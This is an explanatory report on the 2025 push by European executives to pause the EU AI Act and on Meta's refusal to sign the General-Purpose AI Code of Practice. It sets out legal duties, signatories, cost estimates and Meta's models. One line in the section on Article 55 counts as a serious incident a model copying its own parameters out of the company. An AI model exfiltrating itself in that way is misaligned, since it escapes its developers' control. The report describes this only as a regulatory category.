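# The 2025 campaign to pause the EU AI Act and Meta's refusal to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

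## What the AI Act required in July 2025, and what the Code of Practice was for

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to suspend the Act's main obligations for two years, and the Commission refused. Later that month Meta, the company behind Facebook and the Llama models, declined to sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps developers of large AI models comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed it. Both disputes depend on what the law already required and from what date, and Meta's also depends on what signing would have changed.

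### Systems and models

The Act has one set of rules for AI systems, based on the risk they pose, and another for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, based on what they can do (European Parliamentary Research Service, *AI Act*, 2025).

An AI system is, roughly, a finished piece of software that takes in data and works out predictions, content, recommendations or decisions from it. The Act sorts systems by how people use them, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk. The EU bans some uses outright, including social scoring and scraping CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. High-risk uses are legal, but the companies behind them must meet a list of requirements and demonstrate that they have done so in a conformity assessment. Some lower-risk systems have only transparency requirements, such as labelling deep fakes, and the Act places no requirements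 on the rest.

A system can count as high-risk by two routes, which had different start dates. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applicants' CVs or scoring exams. Annex I lists older EU product safety laws, so an AI safety component in a medical device counts as high-risk because those laws cover the device.

Many such products are built on a GPAI model. The Act defines this as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other companies' systems. The definition contains no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, added one. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate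 language, or images or video from text. The figure is only an indicator. For example, a model trained with ten times as many operations that can only transcribe speech meets the criterion but falls outside the definition, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", a risk specific to the most advanced models and large enough to affect the whole EU market. The provider, meaning the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of business users.

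If a software firm builds a CV-sorting tool on one of OpenAI's models, the firm is the provider of a high-risk system and has the duties that apply to hiring software, while OpenAI has those that apply to the model. A bank that has never trained a large model can also fall under the high-risk rules because of its credit-scoring software.

### The original timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations were to take effect in stages. The dates below come from the Act's original wording, mainly the article reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*.

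| Date | What the original text brought in |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses; the Commission's powers to enforce the GPAI duties |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex I products; deadline for GPAI models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

When the companies wrote their letter, then, the bans were in effect and very little else was. The GPAI duties were a month away and the Annex III rules thirteen months away. (An amendment in 2026 moved both high-risk dates back and left the GPAI dates where they were.)

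Providers had to comply with the GPAI rules from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's guidelines said it could take no enforcement action in the first year. The legislators had delayed the article on fines, and the Commission's powers to demand information, test models and order changes only began to apply in August 2026. From 2 August 2026, the Commission would fine any provider that was not fully compliant on that date.

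Article 111(3) gives providers of models already on the market longer, until 2 August 2027, to "take the necessary steps" to comply. The European Commission reads this provision as covering such a model throughout its lifecycle. The Commission also said that these providers need not retrain their models, or make them unlearn material, where that is impossible, where information about the training data no longer exists, or where retrieving it would be disproportionately burdensome. They must disclose and justify each such case.

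### The duties of model providers

Article 53 of the Act, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* reproduces in its 2024 wording, applies to every GPAI provider and contains four main duties:

- Keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and hand it to the authorities on request. The minimum contents include the model's architecture, the number of its parameters, the origin of its training data, the computing power used and the energy consumed.
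- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting the wishes of rights-holders who have reserved their works from text and data mining.
- Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, on an official template.

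Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if they publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) and information on the model's architecture and use. They must still provide the copyright policy and the public summary, and the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and the hardware it runs on adequately secure. The European Commission interprets serious incidents to include serious security breaches, such as someone copying a model's parameters out of the company, or the model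 doing so itself.

The Commission can fine a GPAI provider that breaks these rules, intentionally or through negligence, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. Ignoring a request for information is a separate offence with the same maximum fine. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

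Neither article gives providers much detail about what level of security is "adequate", which evaluations count as state of the art, or how much searching for copyright reservations is enough. With a fine of 3% of turnover possible, companies had good reason to want answers before August 2025, and the Code of Practice was supposed to provide them.

### How the Code came about, and what is in it

Article 56 tasked the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI providers, with organising a code. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from over 1,000 participants from industry, academia and civil society, according to King & Spalding's *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's note to clients. *The European Union's AI code of practice*, by two European Parliament researchers (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), dates the start of drafting to July 2024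 and puts the number of participants in the first round at nearly 1,400.

The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025. The Commission published it on 10 July, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties it explains took effect. The companies that asked for a pause at the start of July therefore did so before the final text was published.

Drafting the code was difficult partly because the participants wanted incompatible things. On copyright, Marcelin and Apraxine write that rights-holders pressed for strict technical measures while model providers pressed for freedom to choose their own, and that the law was vague enough to accommodate either. The politics had also changed, because the Commission had made cutting red tape one of its priorities while the experts were turning an existing law into detailed practical rules. Three drafts failed to satisfy the participants, and the fourth,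 which became the final version, had a mixed reception.

That version contains 40 measures in three chapters.

**Transparency** concerns every GPAI provider. Its centrepiece is a standard form on which a provider records the documentation that Article 53 demands.

**Copyright** also applies to every GPAI provider and has five measures. Signatories promise that their web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) will obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages that a website's owner wants crawlers to leave alone. Robots.txt was not designed for reserving copyright, and rights-holders complained that it gave them too few options, but they could not agree on a replacement. King & Spalding also list commitments not to bypass paywalls, to keep crawlers off known piracy sites, to reduce the risk that a model's output infringes copyright, and to give rights-holders a way to complain.

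The **Safety and Security** chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only providers of models with systemic risk, a group that the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes as a small number of companies. These providers commit to a framework for identifying and analysing systemic risks, to outside scrutiny and stress-testing of their models, to monitoring after release, and to specified security measures. Other providers may also sign this chapter.

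### What signing changed

Signing the Code is voluntary. A senior executive fills in a form and sends it to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can withdraw its signature at any time, and there is no deadline for signing, though the Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025. The Act binds every provider whether or not it signs, so signing affects only how a company shows that it complies.

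A signatory may use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. The AI Office and the AI Board, on which each member state has one representative, first had to find the Code adequate, and they published that finding on 1 August 2025. For signatories, the Commission concentrates on checking whether they keep their commitments, and it may count those commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. It also promised to give the benefit of the doubt to signatories that had not put every measure in place straight after signing.

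This is less protection than some accounts suggested. Articles 53 and 55 give a presumption of conformity to providers that follow harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The authorities must treat those providers as compliant until someone shows otherwise. Providers can rely on a code only until such standards exist, and doing so does not give them the presumption, so King & Spalding was wrong to tell clients that signatories enjoy a "rebuttable presumption of conformity". No harmonised standards existed for GPAI models in July 2025, and the European Parliamentary Research Service notes that the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. No provider could therefore claim the presumption, and the Code was the closest available alternative.

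A provider that does not sign must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the European Commission. Articles 53 and 55 do not define what is adequate, so the best guide is the Commission's guidelines, published eight days after the Code. A non-signatory must report its measures to the AI Office and is expected to explain how they satisfy the Act, for example through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code.

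Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to test their models, throughout each model's life. The Commission says this is because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. A company can also sign only some chapters, but it must then prove by its own means that it complies with the obligations covered by the others.

It is hard to tell from the text how heavy a burden this is. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The gap analysis is a suggestion, and the extra requests are only described as something that "may" happen. Signing makes little difference to how much reporting is expected from developers of the most advanced models, since the AI Office expects them to report proactively either way. There is no penalty for refusing to sign. A company that refused in July 2025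 was accepting an uncertain amount of extra scrutiny, which could not lead to a fine for another year.

The Code was not certain to stay optional, however. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, Article 56 would have allowed the Commission to write common rules for all GPAI providers. The article also lets the Commission approve the existing Code and give it "general validity" across the EU, unless a qualified majority of the member states' experts votes against doing so.

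## The July 2025 letter asking for a two-year pause

On 3 July 2025, thirty days before the GPAI duties took effect, a group of European business leaders published an open letter to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and three of her commissioners: Henna Virkkunen (technology), Stéphane Séjourné (industry) and Valdis Dombrovskis (the economy and simplifying EU law). The text and the signatories' names are on the website of the EU AI Champions Initiative, the coalition that organised the letter.

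### What the executives asked for

The signatories urged the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop", a law postponing the dates when obligations begin to apply. It would have moved the GPAI duties from August 2025 to August 2027 and the high-risk rules from August 2026 to August 2028. The Commission cannot suspend a law on its own, so the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have had to pass the postponement. They had a month to do so before the GPAI duties began to apply.

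The executives asked for a pause and simpler rules, not repeal. They counted "regulatory guardrails" among Europe's advantages and accepted that AI must be subject to rules, provided these were "simplified and practical". The Commission was already preparing a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws, and the executives wanted the pause to leave time for changing the AI Act as well as for complying with it. Those purposes conflict to some extent, because a company that expects the rules to change has less reason to prepare for them.

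The signatories expected AI to transform whole industries, as steam power did. They wrote that EU regulation was "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" and that the guidelines and standards meant to explain the AI Act were unfinished. They argued that this uncertainty held back both European companies that could become leading AI developers and companies in every other industry that wanted to use AI on a large scale. A pause, they said, would help both groups and show investors that Europe was serious about competitiveness.

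The executives named no overlapping laws and no provisions they could not comply with. Mirakl, a French maker of e-commerce software with an executive among the signatories, was more specific. In Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025), Mirakl's Hugo Weber said the company was comfortable with 90% of the Act. He complained about the line between a provider and a "deployer", a company that uses an AI system someone else built. A deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a system becomes a provider, with much heavier duties, and Weber said nobody could define the term. This was a fair point, because the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published that November, still listed guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming. Weber also objected that regulators in 27 countries would interpret the Act differently. A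 pause alone would not have defined "substantial modification" or made regulators interpret the Act consistently.

### Who signed, and who organised it

The number of signatories varies between press reports. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025), following the Financial Times, gave 44, and *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025), an AFP report in The Star, gave 46. The initiative's website now lists 58 signatories, who represent 52 companies, five trade associations and the initiative itself. Some of them probably signed after publication.

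| Group | Signatories include |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing, energy and transport | Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Philips, Siemens Energy, TotalEnergies |
| Banking, insurance and payments | Adyen, Axa, BNP Paribas |
| Retail and consumer goods | Carrefour, Picnic, Ravensburger |
| Developers of AI models | Mistral, Black Forest Labs, ElevenLabs |
| Other software companies | Celonis, Dassault Systèmes, Langdock, Mirakl, Personio |
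| Trade associations | ASD (aerospace and defence), European AI Forum, German AI Association, Dutch and German start-up associations |

Few of these companies train large models, so postponing the GPAI duties would have directly relieved only a handful, chiefly Mistral and Black Forest Labs (both later signed the Code). Companies that build on other firms' models would have waited longer for the information that model providers must give them, a drawback the executives did not mention.

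Some reports confused Siemens with Siemens Energy, a separate company. Kroet (2025), in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, listed Siemens among the companies, but the signatory was Christian Bruch of Siemens Energy. Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, had declined to sign because the proposal did not do enough to address the law's fundamental problems, according to a Reuters report published by Business Today, *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025).

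The letter's organiser, General Catalyst, is a venture capital firm based in San Francisco. It leads the EU AI Champions Initiative, which it launched with more than 60 European companies at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The firm named simpler regulation as one aim in *Launching the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’ to Unlock Europe’s Full Potential* (2025). Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, who signed the letter for the initiative, runs the firm's European business and sits on Mistral's board. General Catalyst's profile of her, *Jeannette zu Fürstenberg*, mentions "various lobbying efforts" and a contribution to the debate on the AI Act.

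At least eight of the 52 companies have financial ties to the firm or to zu Fürstenberg:

- **Mistral and Black Forest Labs.** General Catalyst led Mistral's June 2024 funding round and backed Black Forest Labs in its first, according to BeBeez (2025).
- **Langdock and EthonAI.** The firm co-led Langdock's first round, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Langdock reels in $3M for its LLM-agnostic enterprise chatbot* (2024), and Tech.eu's *EthonAI* names it among that company's investors.
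- **Pelico, Parloa and autone.** The firm announced these investments itself, in General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Pelico* (2025), *Doubling Down on Parloa* (2026) and *Our Investment in autone*. It led Pelico's $40 million round in June 2025, weeks before the letter.
- **Personio.** Zu Fürstenberg's profile counts it among early personal successes as an investor.

Some signatories also have financial ties to one another. ASML led Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round two months after the letter, and General Catalyst took part, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z on Mistral AI’s €1.7 Billion Series* (2025).

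General Catalyst therefore had a direct interest in a delay, mainly through Mistral. That interest does not explain why the heads of Airbus and BNP Paribas signed, and the initiative's website identifies who leads it. But the letter describes its signatories as "leaders of European companies" and does not mention General Catalyst, an American investor.

### Other campaigns for a delay

Three days earlier, close to 30 start-up founders and investors had published a separate letter. According to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025), Johannes Schildt, the founder of the Swedish health company Kry, began drafting it after Sweden's prime minister called for a pause. The signatories included executives of Synthesia, Lovable and Voi. The news site DIGIT also lists the Dutch mapping company TomTom, which appears on both letters.

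The start-ups' case differed in its concern that compliance would be harder for them than for bigger firms, which included many signatories of the second letter. Julia Elf, who co-founded Schildt's new company, told Sifted that bigger firms could afford compliance staff and would "probably be fine", while start-ups might move abroad or lose investors, leaving the market more concentrated.

US technology companies were also lobbying. Kroet reports that Google and others had asked for a grace period to comply with the Code. Several outlets then confused this lobbying with the executives' letter, although neither Alphabet nor Meta is on the list of signatories. Business Today attributed the letter to "tech giants such as Alphabet and Meta", and Ashcroft's *EU CEOs want to stall the AI Act* included both among the European companies behind it.

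In June 2023, while the Act was still a draft, Meta's chief AI scientist joined more than 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens, in signing an earlier letter that asked the European Parliament to pull back the proposed restrictions. They warned that companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw their money, as Fortune (2023) reported. Business leaders were making the argument about competitiveness two years before anyone could complain that the Act's standards were late.

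### Was the guidance really missing?

On 3 July 2025, neither the Code nor the harmonised standards for high-risk systems existed. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for the standards in May 2023, but they missed their deadline of 31 August 2025. Many member states also missed the 2 August deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the high-risk rules.

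Companies can comply without standards, but they lack the presumption of conformity, and in certain cases they must pay an outside body to assess a system they could otherwise assess themselves. When the European Commission consulted companies that develop AI in spring 2025, they most often named the lack of standards, guidance and similar tools as the main obstacle to applying the Act.

This supports a delay to the high-risk rules much better than a delay to the GPAI duties, because the Code came out a week after the letter and the Commission could not fine a model provider for another year. Businesses that wrote to the Commission that autumn also proposed remedies that fitted the problem more closely. Some wanted the high-risk rules postponed until the standards were ready, and others wanted a penalty-free grace period, generally of a year. A fixed two-year pause would have continued even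 if the standards had arrived after six months. The executives gave no reason for choosing two years, though the length makes more sense if they also wanted the rules rewritten.

### What compliance was expected to cost

The executives put no figure on lost competitiveness or the cost of complying. Official estimates cover only part of the compliance cost. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the total for high-risk systems at €100 million to €500 million "by 2025", or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI. Verifying compliance could add another 2–5%. The Commission's 2025 staff paper gives the same range as an annual cost, with no explanation for the change.

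The figures are based on a study by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. They estimated the cost of meeting the requirements for a standard "AI unit" and scaled it up. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains the two most important assumptions. A company that met none of the requirements beforehand would face an extra cost of 17%, but the researchers counted only the additional effort because most companies already do some of the work, such as checking that a system is accurate. They also assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk.

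Critics attacked both assumptions. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, estimated the cost at more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS replied that this figure was grossly exaggerated and probably came from applying the 17% to all AI investment. Applying it to a tenth of that investment gives about €3 billion, before subtracting the cost of work that companies already do. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, argued that the Act's definition of high-risk systems was too broad for the share to be as low as 10%.

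The official total also leaves out quality management systems, the documented internal procedures that the Act requires of high-risk providers. CEPS estimated the cost of setting one up from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already have one and that including the cost would be "misleading". It is plausible that Philips, which makes medical equipment, already has one, but much less plausible that a new company selling software that ranks job applicants does.

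Four years later the Commission's staff wrote that there were still "no reliable calculations" of compliance costs, because most of the Act did not yet apply. They nevertheless estimated that missing standards would add €68 million to €204 million a year. The estimate relies on 44 responses to a survey of companies that had volunteered to apply parts of the Act early. A fifth of respondents expected costs to rise by over 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The rest gave no figure. From these responses the staff derived an average increase of 34% and applied it to the 2021 totals.

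The 34% can be reproduced by taking 80% for the top group, the midpoints for the next two, and zero for everyone who gave no answer. Averaging only those who answered raises it to about 57%, and the extra cost to between €113 million and €340 million a year. Neither range is very reliable with so few responses, but the staff's method probably understated what respondents expected.

None of these figures covers the GPAI duties, which legislators added after 2021. They also measure only the work of complying, so they leave out the loss when a company decides not to launch a product in Europe because it cannot tell which rules apply. The executives may be right that such losses are large, but they offered no evidence of them.

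### The letter against delay

On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individuals, most of them academics, wrote to Virkkunen, Séjourné and Dombrovskis to oppose any delay or reopening of the Act. The organisations included Amnesty International, the European consumer organisation BEUC and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups (EDRi, *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act*, 2025).

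The signatories saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work. They also feared that a limited change to the AI Act would lead to larger ones. Earlier in 2025 the Commission had presented another omnibus as simplification, and in their view it had badly weakened the EU's laws on corporate sustainability. They thought reopening the AI Act could likewise remove protections that had taken years to negotiate, and would itself reduce legal certainty. They wanted the Commission to enforce the Act, base any amendment on a full impact assessment, and set up the advisory forum that gives civil society a formal role under the Act.

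The signatories blamed industry for the late standards, calling its representatives "mainly responsible for delaying this process". They cited reports of industry's influence over the standards work, but no evidence that industry had slowed it. Even if it had, a small company with no seat on the committees would still have had to meet the high-risk rules without standards, and the signatories did not say how it should do so.

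The executives did not discuss the people the Act is supposed to protect. During two more years without high-risk rules, a company could have sold software for rejecting job applicants without first having to show that it met the Act's requirements on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The executives also did not consider companies that had already spent money preparing for August 2026. Consumer groups raised this in the Commission's later consultation, arguing that a delay would discourage firms from investing in compliance.

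## Meta's refusal to sign the Code, and the companies that signed

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the Code, Meta announced that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, gave the reasons in a short LinkedIn post, which the financial news service TheFly reprinted. Kaplan made three claims:

- The Code creates "legal uncertainties for model developers".
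- It contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".
- This "over-reach" will "throttle" the development and release of frontier models (the most advanced ones) in Europe, and stunt European companies that want to build on them.

Kaplan did not name any of the measures he objected to or give an example of an uncertainty. The only support he cited in the post was the executives' letter of 3 July. He attributed it to 44 of Europe's largest businesses, including Siemens, but Siemens had not signed it. The executives wrote the letter before the final Code came out, so they cannot have been judging its measures.

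Meta had decided much earlier not to sign. On 4 February 2025, at a Meta event in Brussels, Kaplan called the planned Code "unworkable and infeasible" and complained of "unnecessary hurdles" for Western open-source models, according to Agence Europe (2025). Euronews (2025) reported the next day that Meta would not sign the Code.

The final text was more favourable to model providers than earlier drafts. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for looser copyright rules, points out that it no longer contained a measure on "memorisation", a model's tendency to store passages of its training data. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that providers had "obtained important concessions" and had "no excuse not to uphold the Code". Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics*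 (2025) notes that some critics thought the drafts had weakened protections for fundamental rights. None of this changed Meta's decision, so its objection probably did not depend on the details of the text.

The claim about legal uncertainty has some basis, because many of the Code's commitments use words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate", and nobody can know in advance what the AI Office will accept. But a company that refuses the Code must work from the Act alone, which is even vaguer, and must persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. Refusing makes a developer's position clearer only if the Code demands things that the Act does not, so Kaplan's case depends mostly on his claim that the Code over-reaches.

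### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

The European Commission denies that the Code goes further than the Act. Its published answer is that the Code "does not impose obligations" and only helps providers meet the ones they already have. This is formally true, because nobody has to sign. But the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's, so an extra demand in the Code can affect companies that refuse to sign. Approval by the AI Office and the AI Board does not settle the question, because they had to decide whether the Code covered the Act's obligations, not whether it went further.

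The Code adds little on web crawling, and what it adds is mostly administrative. NEMO's *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission* sets out the commitment to use only lawfully accessible content. This follows EU copyright law, whose exception for commercial text and data mining already covers only such content. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) describes the commitment as in line with Article 53. Bristows, another law firm, notes that signatories must publish information about their crawlers. They must also give rights-holders a way to complain, and Article 53 mentions neither requirement.

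The measure on infringing outputs is more debatable. Signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. Article 53 requires only a copyright policy, and IAPP points out that the Act does not specify what the policy should contain. The article specifically mentions only respect for rights-holders' opt-outs from data mining, which concerns training data rather than outputs. A developer can therefore argue that the Code turns a duty to have a policy into a duty to build filters, partly to prevent infringement in products that other companies make with the model.

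The reply is that a model can infringe copyright through its output as well as its training, so a policy for complying with copyright law has to cover both. The article introduces the opt-outs with "in particular", which implies that the policy must cover other things too. This broader reading fits the wording better, although it does not make technical safeguards compulsory.

Kaplan's claim is strongest on outside testing. The Code requires providers of models with systemic risk to have qualified independent evaluators assess those models. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, says a provider is exempt if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe or cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Article 55 of the Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation but does not say who must carry it out, and the preamble allows internal or external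 testing.

Defenders of the Code can answer that outside testing is now part of the state of the art, which the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats as the usual minimum for signatories. That is a reasonable view of good practice, but it doesn't show that the law requires outside testing.

The Code goes further than the Act in places, but "far beyond" is an exaggeration, at least for these measures. One mostly restates existing copyright law, another rests on a defensible reading of Article 53, and the rule on outside testing has exceptions. A company that dislikes any of them can also try to comply with the Act in another way.

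Kaplan offered no evidence that the Code would hold back frontier models or the European companies that use them. Most of the compliance work comes from the Act itself, so by refusing to sign, Meta could avoid only the extra work the Code adds.

### Why other developers signed

The first list of signatories, which the Commission published on 1 August 2025, had 26 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Kroet, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, also reports that Elon Musk's company xAI had signed one chapter.

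OpenAI and Anthropic presented the Code as an extension of what they already did. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* cited the company's Preparedness Framework, its 2023 policy on severe risks, and its use of outside experts to test its models. Anthropic wrote that the safety frameworks required by the Code build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Europe needed public visibility into safety practices to benefit from AI with minimal harm. It also wanted the rules to stay flexible, because it had revised its own policy several times in under two years. Signing was probably easier for these two companies than it would be for a developer starting from nothing.

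OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be on good terms with European governments. It announced its decision to sign the Code together with a European expansion, which included partnerships with governments and offers to help build the EU's "AI gigafactories" (very large data centres). In the same post, it complained that regulation had too often taken the limelight in Europe.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said before the deadline that the company would probably sign but needed to read the documents first. In remarks reported by AI Magazine (2025), he said Microsoft wanted "to find a way to be supportive" and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry.

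Google's objections were close to Meta's, but it published them and still signed the Code, as Meta could have done. *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* warned that departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets could harm European competitiveness. Google also said that the Code had improved during drafting and that it would work with the AI Office to keep the Code proportionate.

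xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In a statement reported by Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, it called the copyright provisions "clearly (an) over-reach" and said that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". So xAI accepted the chapter with the rule on outside testing and rejected the copyright measures, which on the whole stay closer to the Act.

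Meta could also have signed only some of the Code's chapters. According to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), the Commission had already clarified that companies could opt out of individual chapters. Meta turned down all three, including the Transparency chapter, which includes a documentation form.

**Mistral and Black Forest Labs** signed both the pause letter and the Code. By 18 July, about two weeks after the letter, Mistral had said that it would sign the Code. Black Forest Labs was missing from the first list of signatories but had joined by April 2026. The executives had asked for more time and simpler rules, but the Commission refused, so the GPAI duties would apply on 2 August. A company could still want a delay and sensibly choose the compliance route that the Commission had said it would trust most. Their decisions undercut Kaplan's use of the letter, since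 the signatories with most at stake in the GPAI rules did not think their concerns required them to refuse the Code.

Meta is the only leading American developer to have refused to sign any part of the Code, but no major Chinese developer has signed it either. DeepSeek and Alibaba are absent from the European Commission's list of signatories.

*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies were under pressure, since non-signatories could expect more scrutiny and signatories could hope for smaller fines if they broke the rules. But "forcing" is too strong, because Meta could refuse the whole Code, and xAI two of its three chapters, without penalty.

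### The shrinking list of signatories

The Commission's list of signatories grew slightly and then lost more than a quarter of its names. The counts below leave out xAI, which the Commission lists separately.

| Date of list | Signatories | Changes since the previous list |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 26 | |
| April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA and re-inventa joined; Re-AuditIA left |
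| 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta joined; eight others left |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 | None |

The eight that left between April and August 2026 were Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. None is a well-known developer of large models, and every large company on the first list was still listed in September.

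The European Commission gives no reason for the drop on its page. The companies may have withdrawn, some perhaps because they decided the commitments were no longer worth keeping, as they disappeared shortly before the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. Or the Commission may have removed some of the eight because they did not qualify, since the Code is open only to companies that provide GPAI models or may do so in future. Either way, the fall from 28 to 21 is poor evidence that leading developers have turned against the Code.

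### What refusal has meant for Meta

Besides having to justify its own methods to the AI Office, Meta missed some practical benefits of signing. The Commission offered to work closely with signatories in particular during the first year, so that they could keep releasing models in the EU without delay. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently. A company outside the taskforce has less chance to influence how the AI Office interprets the Code's measures, and the Office may later compare the company's own measures against them.

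Any extra scrutiny of Meta would come through the enforcement powers that the AI Office has had since 2 August 2026. The office sent information requests that month.

Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 could reach about $6 billion, or 3% of the previous year's turnover. The maximum fine in 2027 would depend on 2026 revenue. PPC Land (2026) reports that Meta took in $56.3 billion in the first quarter, 33% more than a year earlier. If revenue grew at that rate all year, the maximum would rise to about $8 billion. Signing the Code would not have changed the maximum.

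#### Llama and Muse

The Llama models that Meta placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, while its newer models face a different deadline. Meta publishes the older models' weights, but this may not exempt them from the documentation duties. Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and the Commission's guidelines do not count licences with such restrictions as open source. The largest Llama 3.1 model also took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is above the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the open-source exemption would not cover it under any licence.

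Muse, the family of models that Meta introduced in April 2026, gets no such extra time. Meta did not publish the weights of the first version, Muse Spark. By September, it planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 and had not decided about version 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Publishing the weights makes little difference to Meta's duties for the most capable versions, because they very probably carry systemic risk. Meta's AI chief described version 1.3 as competitive with a leading Anthropic model.

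The duties apply once a model is on the EU market. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced on 7 December 2026 that its Muse agent, an assistant that carries out tasks across a user's connected accounts, was available in the EU. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) reports that adults can use it on phones and the web. Under the Act's preamble, a company that sells a product built on its own model has also placed the model on the market. If the model behind the agent carries systemic risk, Articles 53 and 55 both apply to it from 7 December 2026 at the latest. The AI Office supervises the agent as well as the model, because Meta provides both.

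The Commission confirmed on 30 November that Meta had informed it of the launch in advance, as Κωστάκη (2026) reported for the Cyprus News Agency in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*. The Act does not require approval before a company releases a GPAI model, and the Commission's confirmation was not an approval. The launch shows that a developer can refuse the Code and still bring a new AI product to Europe, but it does not show that Meta's compliance measures are adequate, which the AI Office can still examine.

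### Meta and other voluntary commitments

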